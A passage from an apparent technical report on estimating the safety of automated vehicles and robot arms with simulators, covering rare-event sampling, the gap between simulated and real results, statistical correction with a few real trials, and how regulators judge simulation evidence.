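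Testers start 10,000 runs, of which about 100 reach the 10-metre level. They save the state of each of these runs at that moment and restart it 100 times with different random disturbances. About 100 of these 10,000 continuations reach the 2-metre level, and the testers restart them in the same way. About 100 of the final 10,000 end in contact. The total is 30,000 runs, many of them partial, instead of 100 million. The relative error is at least 17%, because each of the three stages contributes an error of 10%. It is usually larger, since continuations from the same saved state share a history.

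Restarting a run means restoring the driving software's memory as well as the cars' positions, which is difficult when the simulation includes a real onboard computer. Splitting also helps little with sudden failures. If a detector loses a pedestrian in a reflective jacket from one image to the next, its earlier scores may show no sign of the problem. The random disturbances still come from an exposure model, and splitting cannot correct errors in that model.

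### Traffic trained to cause crashes

A simulated drive contains thousands of decisions by other road users, and importance sampling becomes unstable when testers alter many of them. A run's weight is the product of one ratio per altered decision. With 100 altered decisions, the weight is about 0.00003 if every ratio is 0.9, and nearly 14,000 if every ratio is 1.1. A few runs with huge weights can dominate the average.

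Shuo Feng, Henry Liu and co-workers addressed this in a 2023 *Nature* study. Their simulated drivers behave normally until a crash is possible. A neural network then sets a higher probability that a nearby driver does something dangerous. If the network raises the probability of a cut-in from 0.001 to 0.1, a cut-in multiplies the run's weight by 0.01, and staying in lane multiplies it by 0.999/0.9, or 1.11. Uneventful moments leave the weight unchanged. The researchers also removed those moments from the network's training data so that it learned only from the dangerous ones, a method they called dense reinforcement learning.

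Researchers tested a real car running the open-source program Autoware among virtual vehicles on a highway track and an urban track in Michigan. Their method needed between 1,000 and 100,000 times fewer tests than testing in ordinary simulated traffic. Michigan Engineering's *Simulated terrible drivers cut the time and cost of AV testing* (2023) gives the reduction in test miles as 99.99%, a factor of 10,000.

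This speed-up is relative to plain simulation with the same model of human traffic. The estimate is faster to produce, but no more accurate than that model. As at the Chinese test site, using virtual vehicles left the car's ability to detect traffic untested. The best manoeuvres for testing a car also depend on its particular weaknesses, which testers don't know at the start. *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024) therefore compares the original method with one that adapts to the tested car, using three vehicle models.

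In October 2026, Liu's team published a full assessment based on this approach. They tested a newer version of Autoware in a simulated copy of Mcity, the University of Michigan's urban test track, in daytime without rain or snow. They first checked the traffic model by measuring how often its simulated human drivers crashed. The rate was 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in five years of Michigan records. The mix of crash types and locations also resembled Ann Arbor's, which makes it less likely that the totals agree only because errors cancel out. The team had no real data for checking traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights.

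Crash records are incomplete. Kalra and Paddock give a national rate of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles and estimate that the rate is 382 when unreported crashes are included. If Michigan's records have a similar gap, a traffic model that matches them produces only about half as many crashes as real drivers do.

Autoware crashed 3.01 times per thousand miles in the test, about 1,000 times as often as human drivers. Even if the traffic model were off by a factor of two, Autoware would still be far more crash-prone than human drivers, but the same error could reverse the conclusion about a car that seemed slightly safer than a human driver. Autoware also stopped unexpectedly and could not get through certain roundabouts, and its developers then fixed these problems.

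In the same study, Liu and colleagues also tested a separate set of predefined scenarios, deliberately including more high-risk cases. Autoware hit the pedestrian in 79% of the cases where the pedestrian crossed away from a crosswalk and in none of the cases at a crosswalk. Because the cases were hand-picked, these percentages do not estimate crash rates in real driving.

Autoware crashed too often, once every 332 miles, to show how well the method works for rare failures. Plain simulation would have produced 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, a distance that is easy to simulate. It would need about 33 million miles for a car that crashed as rarely as human drivers do.

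## How far simulated results differ from real ones

A crash rate or operating envelope that comes from a simulator describes the simulated system, and the real one may behave differently. Engineers call the difference between simulated and real behavior the reality gap. They measure it by running the same tests in simulation and in the real world and comparing the results.

### False confidence and false alarms

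A simulator creates false confidence when the system passes in simulation but fails in reality, and a false alarm when the reverse happens. For example, if the simulated fog is too thin, an automatic brake will detect simulated pedestrians that it would miss on a real road, creating false confidence. Fog that is too thick causes false alarms. False confidence is usually worse, because the public discovers the failure before the testers do. False alarms waste engineers' time and make the operating envelope look smaller than it is.

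An experiment with a cheap robot arm shows how common each error can be. Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, built a digital twin of an SO-101, a 3D-printed arm with about $120 to $150 worth of parts. The tasks included putting objects in a bin and placing a named object between two others. Four of the five control programs were neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The fifth was a language model that wrote code to move the arm and left the grasping to one of the four networks. Each program attempted the same 45 layouts of objects once in the twin and once on a real table, which makes 225 pairs of runs:

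| | Succeeded on the real arm | Failed on the real arm |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded in simulation** | 69 | 57 |
| **Failed in simulation** | 10 | 89 |

Simulated and real results matched in 70% of the pairs, but 57 of the 126 simulated successes (45%) failed in reality, while only 10 of the 99 simulated failures succeeded. A robot never performs exactly the same way twice, so some pairs would differ even with a perfect simulator, but chance alone should produce about equal numbers of the two kinds of mismatch.

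Hickok traced many of the extra failures to the plastic bin, which was far lighter in reality than in the twin. A run fails if the bin moves more than half an inch, and the arm kept knocking the real one out of place. Many of the larger objects in the twin were also 70% to 90% of their real size.

In *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing*, Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) reviewed 235 studies of the reality gap in driving. They want researchers to publish all four counts, as in the table above, because the two types of error have different consequences.

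### Where the differences arise

Lambertenghi's team divide a driving test into six parts, each of which can be real or simulated. Any simulated part can differ from its real counterpart:

| Part of the test | Example of a difference |
|---|---|
| Scenery and weather | The simulated road is evenly wet, but the real one has an icy patch |
| Other road users | Simulated pedestrians walk at a steady pace, but real ones hesitate or run |
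| Sensors | The simulator draws a reflective jacket as matt cloth |
| Localisation | The simulator supplies the car's exact position, but the real car's estimate is a metre out |
| Vehicle dynamics | The real brakes take longer to build up pressure |
| Computer and software | The real computer takes longer to process an image |

A small difference in how one vehicle behaves can change what another does. At the Chinese test site that mixes real and virtual cars, Cui and colleagues sent three of each through a junction, using a method that lets the cars agree on who goes first. For comfort, one real car braked more gently than it had in simulation. This triggered an emergency response in another car, which stopped suddenly in the middle of the junction. All six cars still crossed safely.

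Errors can also cancel out. In the earlier example, the twin left out a brake delay, and a friction estimate that was too low made up for the omission at 20 m/s but not at other speeds. Correcting the friction without adding the delay would make the model more realistic but its prediction at 20 m/s worse.

More than half of the 235 studies in the review dealt only with sensors (84) or only with the driving scenario (51). Only 21 dealt solely with the vehicle's steering, braking and acceleration. Seven examined localisation, but none made it the main subject.

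### Why a realistic picture is not enough

How real a simulator looks is a poor guide to whether its test verdicts are right, though people tend to judge simulators that way. The most realistic-looking reconstruction of the Atlanta street, for example, had large distance errors. Even accurate sensor data may not be enough, because a neural network can respond differently to real and synthetic images that look alike to a person. The verdict can also be wrong when the simulated car behaves almost as the real one does.

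In the braking example, a car travelling at 20 m/s with a friction coefficient of 0.64 and a reaction time of 0.5 seconds stops in about 42 metres. If the camera detects the pedestrian at 50 metres, the car stops with about 8 metres to spare. A simulator that puts the detection range at 55 metres has a serious sensor error, but it still correctly predicts that the car will stop in time.

At 22 m/s, the simulated car stops less than half a metre from the pedestrian. Suppose the simulated images match the real ones exactly, but the real computer takes 0.05 seconds longer than the simulated one. The real car travels another 1.1 metres and hits the pedestrian. It fails a test that the simulated car passed, even though the images matched and the cars moved almost identically.

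Boundary mapping deliberately concentrates its runs on cases near the line between pass and fail, so a simulator whose pass/fail results are correct in 95% of randomly chosen cases may be correct much less often in these.

Few studies measure the whole path from sensor data to verdict. Of the 235 studies in the review, 107 compared sensor data or detections, 96 driving behaviour, 37 vehicle dynamics and 34 safety outcomes such as collisions. Only 61 used measures from at least two of these four groups, and three used all four. Eight reported a rate of passes and failures or of disengagements (moments when the driving software hands over control). Even using measures from all four groups does not show that a difference in the images caused a difference in the verdict, and the reviewers could not determine how many studies had established such a link.

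Most of the studies (179, or 76%) proposed a way to reduce the gap. Of the 103 that did this without also measuring the gap, 15 did not substantively evaluate whether their method worked. The review covers only peer-reviewed work in English since 2018, so it leaves out companies' unpublished comparisons, which could be better or worse.

### The same tests in different simulators

Real trials are expensive, so researchers often compare simulators with each other rather than with reality. Sorokin and colleagues ran 592 scenarios in both a fast and a detailed simulator while developing SimFusion, their method for choosing between the two. For the driving program Autoware Mini, the fast simulator supplies the exact positions of obstacles and uses a simple formula for the car's motion. The detailed one, CARLA, simulates the lidar and the forces on the car's body. These simulators gave the same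 verdict in 78.5% of scenarios. For FrenetiX, a program that plans a car's path, a different pair of simulators agreed in 62.3%.

These figures overstate how well the simulators match, because failures were rare and nearly all the agreement was on passes. The two simulators agreed on a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. The paper's other figures imply that a simulator that always reported a pass would have matched the detailed one more often than the other simulator did, in at least 81% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 73% for FrenetiX.

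It is unclear whether the fast simulators more often missed failures or raised false alarms. Sorokin's team write that they mostly missed failures, but the team's published precision and recall figures imply more false alarms than misses. Both errors matter when searching for failures. In a test where another car cuts in, searches in the fast simulator averaged 612 runs each without finding any failure that CARLA confirmed. Searches in CARLA averaged 129 failures in 320 runs.

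SimFusion reduced the number of detailed simulator runs by 31%, but some passes in the fast simulator were false. The researchers took a sample of emergency-braking tests that had passed in the fast simulator and repeated them in CARLA, where 20% failed. The corresponding figure for FrenetiX was 16%. The researchers didn't test a real car, so even the confirmed failures were observed only in the detailed simulators.

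Lambertenghi's team cite earlier work in which the same driver-assistance system produced different results in different simulators, and different results again in reality. One response is to use several simulators as "digital siblings" and combine their predictions, which the researchers who proposed it checked against a digital twin of a small-scale car. Another method, MultiSim, searches for failures across simulators. This can filter out errors specific to one simulator, but simulators may share an error, such as rendering all clothing as matt cloth.

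Checking a simulator against a small physical car is cheaper than checking it against a full-size one. *Mind the Gap!* (2021), by Andrea Stocco and co-workers, compared the behaviour of a Donkey Car, a small self-driving car popular with researchers, with that of its digital twin. According to the review, failures found in simulation transferred only partly to the physical car. Even a perfect match would not have validated a simulator for full-size cars, which have different weight, tyres and sensors.

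### Variation between identical runs

Before attributing a difference between simulated and real results to the reality gap, testers need to know how much the results vary when the same test is repeated. Runs of the same simulation can differ because its programs run in parallel and their messages arrive in a slightly different order each time. Bulat's team, for instance, got two different outcomes from the same CARLA case.

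Suppose a system passes a test 90% of the time, both in simulation and in reality. If testers run the test once in each, the two results will differ in 18% of comparisons (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), even though the simulator is perfect. A measured disagreement of 20% would be almost no evidence of a gap between simulation and reality. Testers can find this baseline by repeating the simulated test and measuring how often its results differ from each other.

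Search results vary even more, because the search algorithm is also random. When Sorokin's team repeated the same emergency-braking search in CARLA six times, the number of failures found ranged from 32 to 150. Comparing a single search from each of two simulators would therefore provide little information about either simulator.

Real tests vary too. Before each run on the real arm, Hickok compared the overhead camera's view with a reference picture. Across the 225 runs, the camera moved by no more than 2.6 pixels and the brightness changed by no more than 7%.

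Repeating a test averages out random variation but does not correct a wrong model. Even if Hickok had run the twin ten thousand times, the simulated bin would still have been too heavy.

### Ranking systems and predicting their success rates

Some decisions only require testers to know which of several systems is best. Hickok's twin did this well, although it overstated every program's success:

| Control program | Success in simulation | Success on the real arm |
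|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol, with Galaxea 0.5 for grasping | 38 of 45 (84%) | 29 of 45 (64%) |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 of 45 (67%) | 24 of 45 (53%) |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 of 45 (56%) | 11 of 45 (24%) |
| π0.5 | 22 of 45 (49%) | 8 of 45 (18%) |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 of 45 (24%) | 7 of 45 (16%) |

A buyer using the simulated results would have picked the right one of the five, but a buyer who required 80% success would have accepted a program that actually achieves 64%. This error matters for defining an operating envelope, which depends on whether a system's performance is acceptable rather than on which system is better.

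The perfect ranking was also partly luck. On the real arm, the last two programs were only one success apart, so testing on another 45 layouts could easily have reversed their order.

Robotics researchers usually report the correlation between simulated and real success rates, which measures whether the two rise and fall together. A constant error does not affect it. If three programs succeed 20%, 40% and 60% of the time in reality and 50%, 70% and 90% of the time in simulation, the correlation is a perfect 1.00, even though every prediction is 30 points too high.

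To measure ranking errors, researchers use the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV):

MMRV = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxⱼ ( |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × V(i, j) )

Here n is the number of programs, Rᵢ is the real success rate of program i, and V(i, j) is 1 if the simulator puts programs i and j in the wrong order and 0 otherwise. Suppose three programs have real success rates of 0.80, 0.60 and 0.55, and the simulator swaps the last two. The largest violation is 0 for the first program and 0.05 for each of the others, so the MMRV is 0.10/3, or about 0.03. Swapping two programs with very different real success rates would raise the MMRV much more. Hickok's MMRV was 0.

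A simulator ranks systems correctly if its errors affect them all about equally. In Hickok's experiment, the twin overstated success by 31 points for two programs but by only 9 for another. With errors that uneven, a program that leads by less than 22 points in simulation could be worse in reality.

In other recent robot experiments, simulation also predicted rankings better than success rates. *MANIGUARD* (2026) tested whether robots work safely, and its three control programs ranked in the same order in simulation and in reality in all four settings. The correlation between simulated and real results was 0.91 for completing the task and 0.88 for completing it safely. One program knocked an object over before opening a drawer, both in simulation and on the real robot, but simulation did not predict how often such unsafe behaviour happened.

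Simulated and real results tend to agree most closely on simple tasks. *MolmoSpaces* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 between its simulator and 752 real trials of picking up objects, with less certain results for opening and closing things. In the cluttered scenes of *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (2026), five programs still ranked in the same order in simulation and reality, but the correlation was 0.79. *X2Real* (2026) found a correlation of 0.96 on general tasks, which fell to 0.74 with three precision tasks included. A robot can also succeed in both settings but behave differently in each. In one task, it succeeded 100% of the time in reality and 80% in simulation, but its movements differed.

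Some simulators understate real success rates, so Hickok's advice to treat simulated rates as an upper bound does not apply to every simulator. In *DREAM* (2026), tests in reconstructed scenes ranked three programs correctly on two tasks but mostly understated their success, by 7 to 14 points. No standard discount converts a simulated rate into a real one, so testers have to measure the error of their own simulator. They can then correct for it statistically with a few real trials.

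A simulator that matches real results well for one set of robots may not do so for another. Hickok cites SIMPLER, an influential simulator for testing robot control programs. When other researchers checked it against new real trials, its ranking of the programs agreed only weakly with the ranking from those trials.

### Video models as robot simulators

A conventional simulator needs a model of every object and its physics, which is hard to build for cloth, liquids or people. In *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*, Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) instead used a world model, which they made by training the video generator Veo 2 further on recordings of robots. Given a picture of the scene and the robot's planned movements, the model generates what the robot's four cameras would see next. The control program responds to those images, and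 the cycle repeats for eight seconds. People then watch the video and judge whether the robot succeeded.

Researchers used a video model to test eight versions of the Gemini Robotics control program on 80 combinations of scene and instruction, and repeated the tests on real two-armed robots. The model ranked the versions accurately. Its predicted success rates correlated strongly with the real ones but were too low.

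They then used an image generator to add a soft toy to the scenes, change the background or replace the object to be moved. For the version that had done best in ordinary scenes, the model correctly predicted that the toys would matter least and the new object most. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.86 with real success rates and an MMRV of 0.06. Different versions were harder to compare on new objects because all of them did badly.

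Video models may be most useful for finding dangerous behaviour that nobody would want to stage with a real person. The simulated robot touched a human hand when told to "grab the red block" in a hurry, and when told to close a laptop, it did so with scissors still lying on it. Both failures happened again when the researchers restaged the scenes with real props.

The generated physics is still unreliable when the robot touches things, especially small ones. In one video, an object appeared from nowhere while the gripper was handling another. The eight-second videos are also too short for many household jobs, and people have to judge the results, which limits how many runs are practical.

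In newer work, too, simulators rank control programs well but estimate their success rates inaccurately. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) compared four control programs, at several stages of training, on four tasks that included threading a rope and sweeping up a pile. Results in its learned simulator correlated strongly with real ones but were slightly too high. More seriously, according to work that Hickok cites, publicly released world models often predict success for attempts that failed in reality. One possible reason is that robots' training recordings are mostly of successful demonstrations and so include few failures, such as a dropped cup.

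### Where simulation has agreed with reality

Simulated results can be very close to real ones when most of the test is real. Cui's team compared their mixed tests with tests that used only real cars in five situations, including following another car, changing lanes and using a roundabout. The correlation between vehicle movements in the two kinds of test was between 0.985 and 0.993. The tested car was real, so the mixed tests did not have to simulate its tyres, brakes or computer.

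The builders made this assessment themselves, and they compared movements rather than test verdicts. They first stretched and compressed the timing of the recordings so that similar movements lined up, which can hide delays that may decide whether a car stops soon enough. The mixed tests did show stronger oscillations than the real ones, which the builders attribute mainly to delays in the system and simplified models of the other vehicles.

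Careful modelling also helps. In a comparison cited by Hickok, hand-modelled scenes and objects gave a correlation of 0.90 with real robot results, while a default automatic reconstruction gave 0.51. Hickok tuned each reconstructed object's appearance and physical properties to match the real one, but a single wrong weight can matter a lot, as the bin shows.

A simulator can also show which conditions are difficult even if its success rates are wrong. Hickok trained one copy of a control program on real demonstrations and tested it on the real arm, then trained another on simulated demonstrations and tested it in the twin. The 906 matched pairs of runs covered 15 combinations of task and object type. The copy tested on the real arm succeeded 61% of the time and the copy tested in the twin 45%, but the first had twice as much training data, so the difference does not measure the simulator's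 error.

The two copies nevertheless performed poorly on much the same combinations (the correlation across all 15 was 0.86). They also failed in similar ways. With familiar objects, most failures on tasks that required precise positioning came from putting the right object in the wrong place (69% in reality and 62% in simulation). With unfamiliar kinds of object, most came from choosing the wrong object or failing to grasp it (74% in reality and 93% in simulation). An engineer with only the simulated results would have known which conditions to test first on the real arm.

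## Combining many simulated runs with a few real trials

A simulator that overstates a system's success rate can still help testers estimate the true rate if they measure the error and correct for it. They run a small number of cases both in simulation and in reality, subtract the simulated results from the real ones, and add the average difference to the average of a much larger set of simulated runs.

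Statisticians call a simulated result used in this way a control variate, meaning a quantity that is easy to obtain and tends to rise and fall with one that is harder to obtain. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (2022) describes control variates as a basic technique for making simulation estimates more precise. In *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023), Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues developed a closely related method for scientists who have a few measurements and many predictions from a machine-learning system. The method requires no assumptions about how good the predictions are, so the predictions can come from a simulator instead.

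### A worked example

Suppose the maker of the automatic brake draws 10,000 situations at random from its exposure model and simulates them all. The brake stops in time in 90% of them. Testers then draw another 100 situations from the same model, simulate each one and also stage it on a track:

| | Succeeded on the track | Failed on the track |
|---|---|---|
| **Succeeded in simulation** | 78 | 10 |
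| **Failed in simulation** | 2 | 10 |

In these 100 situations the brake succeeded 80 times on the track and 88 times in simulation, so the simulator was 8 points too optimistic. The corrected estimate is

0.90 + 0.80 − 0.88 = 0.82

The simulated success rate was 88% in the 100 paired situations and 90% in the large set, which suggests that the paired situations were slightly harder than usual. The correction therefore raises the track result by 2 points, from 80% to 82%.

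It also makes the estimate more precise. The standard error of the track result alone is √(0.80 × 0.20 / 100) = 0.040. For the corrected estimate, what matters is how much the difference between the real and simulated results varies from pair to pair. The difference is +1 in two pairs, −1 in ten and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.12 − 0.08² = 0.1136. The large simulated set adds a little uncertainty of its own:

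standard error = √(0.1136/100 + 0.90 × 0.10/10,000) ≈ 0.034

Track trials alone would need about 140 runs to be this precise. The 10,000 simulated runs are therefore worth about 40 extra track trials.

### The formula and its assumptions

In general, with n pairs and k additional simulated runs,

estimate = (1/n) × Σ (Fᵢ − βGᵢ) + (β/k) × Σ G′ⱼ

Fᵢ is the real result of case i, Gᵢ is the simulated result of the same case, and G′ⱼ is the result of an additional simulated run. The weight β determines how much the simulated results count. Setting β to 1 gives the correction above, and setting it to 0 leaves the simulated results out.

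For any fixed weight, the estimate is unbiased even if the simulator is badly wrong. The formula adds the simulated average once and subtracts it once, so the simulator's error cancels on average. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) uses the same formula to reduce human annotation, with automatic predictions in place of the simulator.

The cancellation works only if the paired cases and the additional runs come from the same mix of situations. That mix must also match the real use whose success rate the testers want to know. The usual standard error also assumes that the cases are independent and that there are enough of them. If engineers tune the simulator on the same trials they use to correct it, it will fit those trials better than others and the measured error will be too small.

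Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023) point out in *PPI++* that a weight of 1 can make the result less certain than the real data alone if the predictions are inaccurate. This would have happened with Hickok's robot arm, where the differences between simulated and real results had a variance of 0.254, compared with 0.228 for the real results. Even with unlimited extra runs in the twin, the corrected estimate would have been less precise than an estimate from the real trials alone.

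The remedy is to choose the weight from the data:

β = k/(k + n) × Cov(F, G) / Var(G)

For the robot arm, the weight would be about 0.45 with a very large number of simulated runs. In the braking example it is 0.71, which changes the estimate to 0.814 and the standard error to 0.033. Choosing the weight from the same pairs used for the estimate introduces a very small bias, which testers can avoid by setting some pairs aside to choose the weight.

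### The limit set by correlation

Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim2Val*, derive the variance of the estimate at the best weight. It implies that n pairs are worth

n / (1 − r² × k/(k + n))

real trials, where r is the correlation between the paired results. As the number of simulated runs grows, the multiplier approaches 1/(1 − r²) but never exceeds it:

| Correlation between paired results | Largest possible multiplier |
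|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.1 |
| 0.5 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 50 |

The correlation in the braking example is 0.58, so the limit is about 1.5. The 10,000 simulated runs already come within 1% of it, so another million would make almost no difference. A better simulator or more track trials would help.

This correlation is measured across individual pairs of simulated and real runs, not across the average success rates of several programs. It was only 0.46 for Hickok's twin, even though the twin ranked five programs perfectly. At that correlation, each real trial combined with simulation would be worth at most 1.3 real trials without it.

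Random variation between runs lowers the correlation even if the simulator is perfect. If a brake fails at random, regardless of the conditions, r is zero and the simulator doesn't improve the estimate, even though its overall success rate is exactly right. This is because the method doesn't rely on that rate and uses the simulator only to tell easier cases from harder ones.

### Trials saved in practice

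In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) applied prediction-powered inference to a robot arm that picks up objects and puts them down elsewhere. They bought about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and generated a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They used up to about 2,100 objects from an existing library for the additional simulated runs. They scored each attempt from 0 to 1, with partial credit for a successful grasp.

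They tested two control programs: a small one trained only to put a tomato on a plate, and π0, a general-purpose program that they had trained further on seven objects. Each test used 60 paired evaluations:

| Test | Correlation | Variance of real scores | Variance of differences | Real evaluations saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato program, other objects | 0.70 | 0.104 | 0.054 | Over 25% |
| π0, four starting positions | 0.59 | 0.138 | 0.090 | Over 20% |
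| π0, the three easier positions | −0.05 | 0.014 | 0.029 | None |

In the last test, the average real score was 0.98, so there was almost no variation for the simulator to predict.

The variances suggest that the first test could have saved nearly half of the real evaluations. The actual saving was smaller, probably because the team used confidence intervals that are valid for any number of trials, which must allow for a wider range of values once the correction is included. Badithela and colleagues warn that the intervals in *Sim2Val* lack this guarantee of validity and can be too narrow when there are few pairs.

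They also found an easy way to raise the correlation. A single simulated attempt may fail because the object was a few millimetres out of place, so they ran each attempt from 20 slightly different positions and averaged the scores.

Simulation can replace many more real trials when it starts from a recording of the real event. Luo and colleagues reconstructed 138 real drives through intersections in simulation and measured how close the car came to another vehicle in each version. The real and simulated distances had a correlation of 0.995. With 781 additional simulated drives, the 138 pairs were as informative as 807 real drives. More simulated drives would have helped further, up to a limit of about 100 real drives per pair at that correlation.

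The same researchers had less success with a four-legged robot, whose simulated and real errors in following speed commands had a correlation of only 0.07. They trained a small network to predict the real error from the simulated error and the command, which raised the correlation to 0.62. They report that matching the result without simulation would have taken 38% more real tests. But this figure seems to leave out the real trials used to train the network, and the variances they report imply only about 6% more.

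*Beyond Binary Success* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports three repetitions of the procedure for the program π0.5, using 20 pairs of real and simulated runs at a time, with 1,000 additional simulated runs. The real trials alone gave success rates of 75%, 55% and 75%. The corrected estimates were 70%, 66% and 71%, all closer to the 65% measured in a separate set of 300 real trials.

However, simulation and reality disagreed in 19 of the 60 pairs, and their correlation was only 0.32, which limits the multiplier to 1.12. The team used a weight of 1, which should have increased the standard error of each estimate from about 10 points to about 12. Much of the improvement was probably luck, because three repetitions are too few to measure the spread of an estimate.

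Newer methods do not need pairs. *X4Val* (Luo, Watson and colleagues, 2026) trained a network on the results of five earlier versions of a driving program, then used its predictions as the control variate for the current version. With 200 results from the current version, this reduced the variance by 38.4%, making the estimate about as precise as one from 325 results without the control variate. The experiment used detailed simulation in place of real driving. Results from older versions can train the network, but the estimate itself can include only cases that represent the current version's use.

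Testers can also get more from each real trial by scoring how much progress the program made instead of only whether it succeeded. According to *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey of research on robot hands, one such method cut real trials by about 45%. One difference between programs took 80 pass/fail trials to establish, but 18 with a continuous score. Simulation has so far offered less for such comparisons. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026), which shares its title with another paper, notes that existing methods for combining real and simulated trials do not cover comparing two programs.

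### Failures too rare to appear in the real trials

Suppose a brake fails in 100 of a million simulated runs, or one in 10,000. Testers then run 100 pairs and see no failures on the track or in simulation. Every difference is zero, so the formula leaves the simulated rate unchanged and gives it a standard error of 0.00001. The estimate appears accurate to within about 10%.

That precision is false. With 95% confidence, 100 pairs without a mismatch show only that the brake fails unexpectedly in fewer than about 3% of cases, a limit 300 times the estimated failure rate. The pairs cannot show whether the simulator is right about an event that none of them contains.

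Even with a correlation of 0.9 between simulated and real results, 100 pairs of simulated runs and real trials provide at most as much information as about 530 real trials. That is too few to show that a failure rate is below one in 10,000, which takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Importance sampling can reduce that number, but only if testers know which situations are dangerous.

Measuring something that varies in every trial, such as the distance to the nearest vehicle, raises the correlation, but even a precise average distance does not show how often the distance falls to zero. *Sim2Val* acknowledges that its method covers averages and may therefore miss safety problems.

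### When the real trials do not represent real use

Suppose that 80% of a brake's real use is in clear weather and 20% in fog, and that its success rates are:

| | Clear weather | Fog | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 95% | 70% | 90% |
| Reality | 95% | 30% | 82% |

If the testers stage all their trials in clear weather, they will find no average error and report 90%. If they stage half in fog because they expect trouble there, they will find an average error of 20 points and report 70%. Both figures are wrong, and more trials with the same mix of weather would make the testers more confident without correcting the error.

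The testers can avoid this by correcting each condition separately. The simulator's error is zero in clear weather and 40 points in fog, and fog makes up 20% of use, so the overall correction is 8 points and the estimate is 82%. This method requires an accurate exposure model and real trials in every condition where the error might differ.

The additional simulated cases can also be unrepresentative. In Badithela's second test, π0 averaged 0.825 on the real objects and 0.820 on their simulated copies, but only 0.772 on the library objects, so the correction lowers the estimate to about 0.78. This adjustment is right only if the library is a fair sample of the objects the program will be judged on. The team had to assume that the two collections were comparable because no large set of real objects with matching 3D models existed.

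### Bayesian borrowing

The main alternative is Bayesian borrowing, which treats simulated results as weaker evidence of the same kind as real ones. The Acquisition Innovation Research Center's *Digital Transformation in Test and Evaluation* (2023) reports work on Bayesian methods for American weapons testing that combine evidence from simulation, contractors' tests, developmental tests and operational tests.

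One common form, the power prior, discounts the simulated data by raising their likelihood to a power a between 0 and 1:

posterior ∝ likelihood of real data × (likelihood of simulated data)ᵃ × initial prior

In the braking example, a = 0.01 would make the 10,000 simulated runs count as 100 trials with 90 successes. Combining these with the 80 successes in 100 track trials gives an estimate of about 85%, with a standard deviation of 0.025. This looks more precise than the corrected estimate of 82%, but it includes half of the simulator's upward bias. The estimate would be 80% with a = 0 and almost 90% with a = 1.

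Borrowing doesn't need paired runs, and it can benefit from a simulator that gets the overall rate right but cannot predict individual failures. The discount, a, is hard to choose. A version called the normalized power prior estimates it along with the success rate, but a few real trials provide little information about what it should be.

When failures are rare, the estimated failure rate depends more on the simulator than on how much testers discount its runs. If they count the million simulated runs with 100 failures as only 10,000 runs with one failure, adding 100 track trials without a failure still gives an estimate of about one in 10,000. This is almost the same as the simulator's own rate, so testers need other reasons to believe it.

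## How regulators and test authorities judge a simulation

Authorities for cars, medical devices and weapons take much the same approach to deciding whether to trust a company's simulator. They establish what decision the simulation will support, how much that decision depends on it and how much harm a wrong answer could do. They demand more proof of accuracy as the dependence and potential harm increase. They also accept results only for conditions in which someone has compared the simulator with reality.

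### Matching the evidence to the decision

In November 2023, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued guidance on the credibility of medical device simulations, drawing on a 2018 standard from the engineering society ASME. Under this guidance, the device maker first states the question it has to answer and the "context of use", meaning what the model will contribute to the answer. It then rates the model's risk, which depends on the model's influence (how much weight it carries compared with other evidence) and the consequences of a wrong decision.

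The same simulator can therefore need very different evidence for different uses. For the automatic brake, the ratings might look like this:

| Use of the fog simulator | Influence | Harm if it is wrong | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing which fog tests to stage on a track | Low | Low | A rough comparison with real fog |
| Filling in results between track tests at 30 and 60 metres' visibility | Medium | High | Agreement with real tests at several points in that range |
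| Serving as the only evidence that the brake works at 20 metres | High | High | Close agreement with real tests at 20 metres |

As the last row shows, validating the simulator at 20 metres' visibility requires real tests at that visibility, so simulation cannot be the only evidence. It still saves work by covering many other speeds, pedestrians and road surfaces at the same visibility.

A maker also has to show that its validation is relevant to the intended use. For example, comparing the simulator with reality in fog on a dry road and in clear air on a wet road doesn't show that it is accurate in fog on a wet road.

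### The UN rules for self-driving vehicles

On June 24, 2026, the UN's vehicle forum voted for two sets of rules for self-driving vehicles, both with the same technical requirements. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members accept one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition of approvals (The Straits Times, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN*, 2026).

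Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft on July 30, and they have six months to object. It will take effect unless more than a fifth of the 62 parties, meaning at least 13, object. The June vote was unanimous among the parties that took part, so the regulation will probably enter into force at the end of January 2027.

The global regulation, by contrast, binds carmakers only where a country writes it into national law. Twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, approved its entry in a global registry on the day of the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a page on a website that tracks vehicle rules. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each party is expected to begin the process of adopting the rules into national law, and must give its reasons if it decides it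 cannot.

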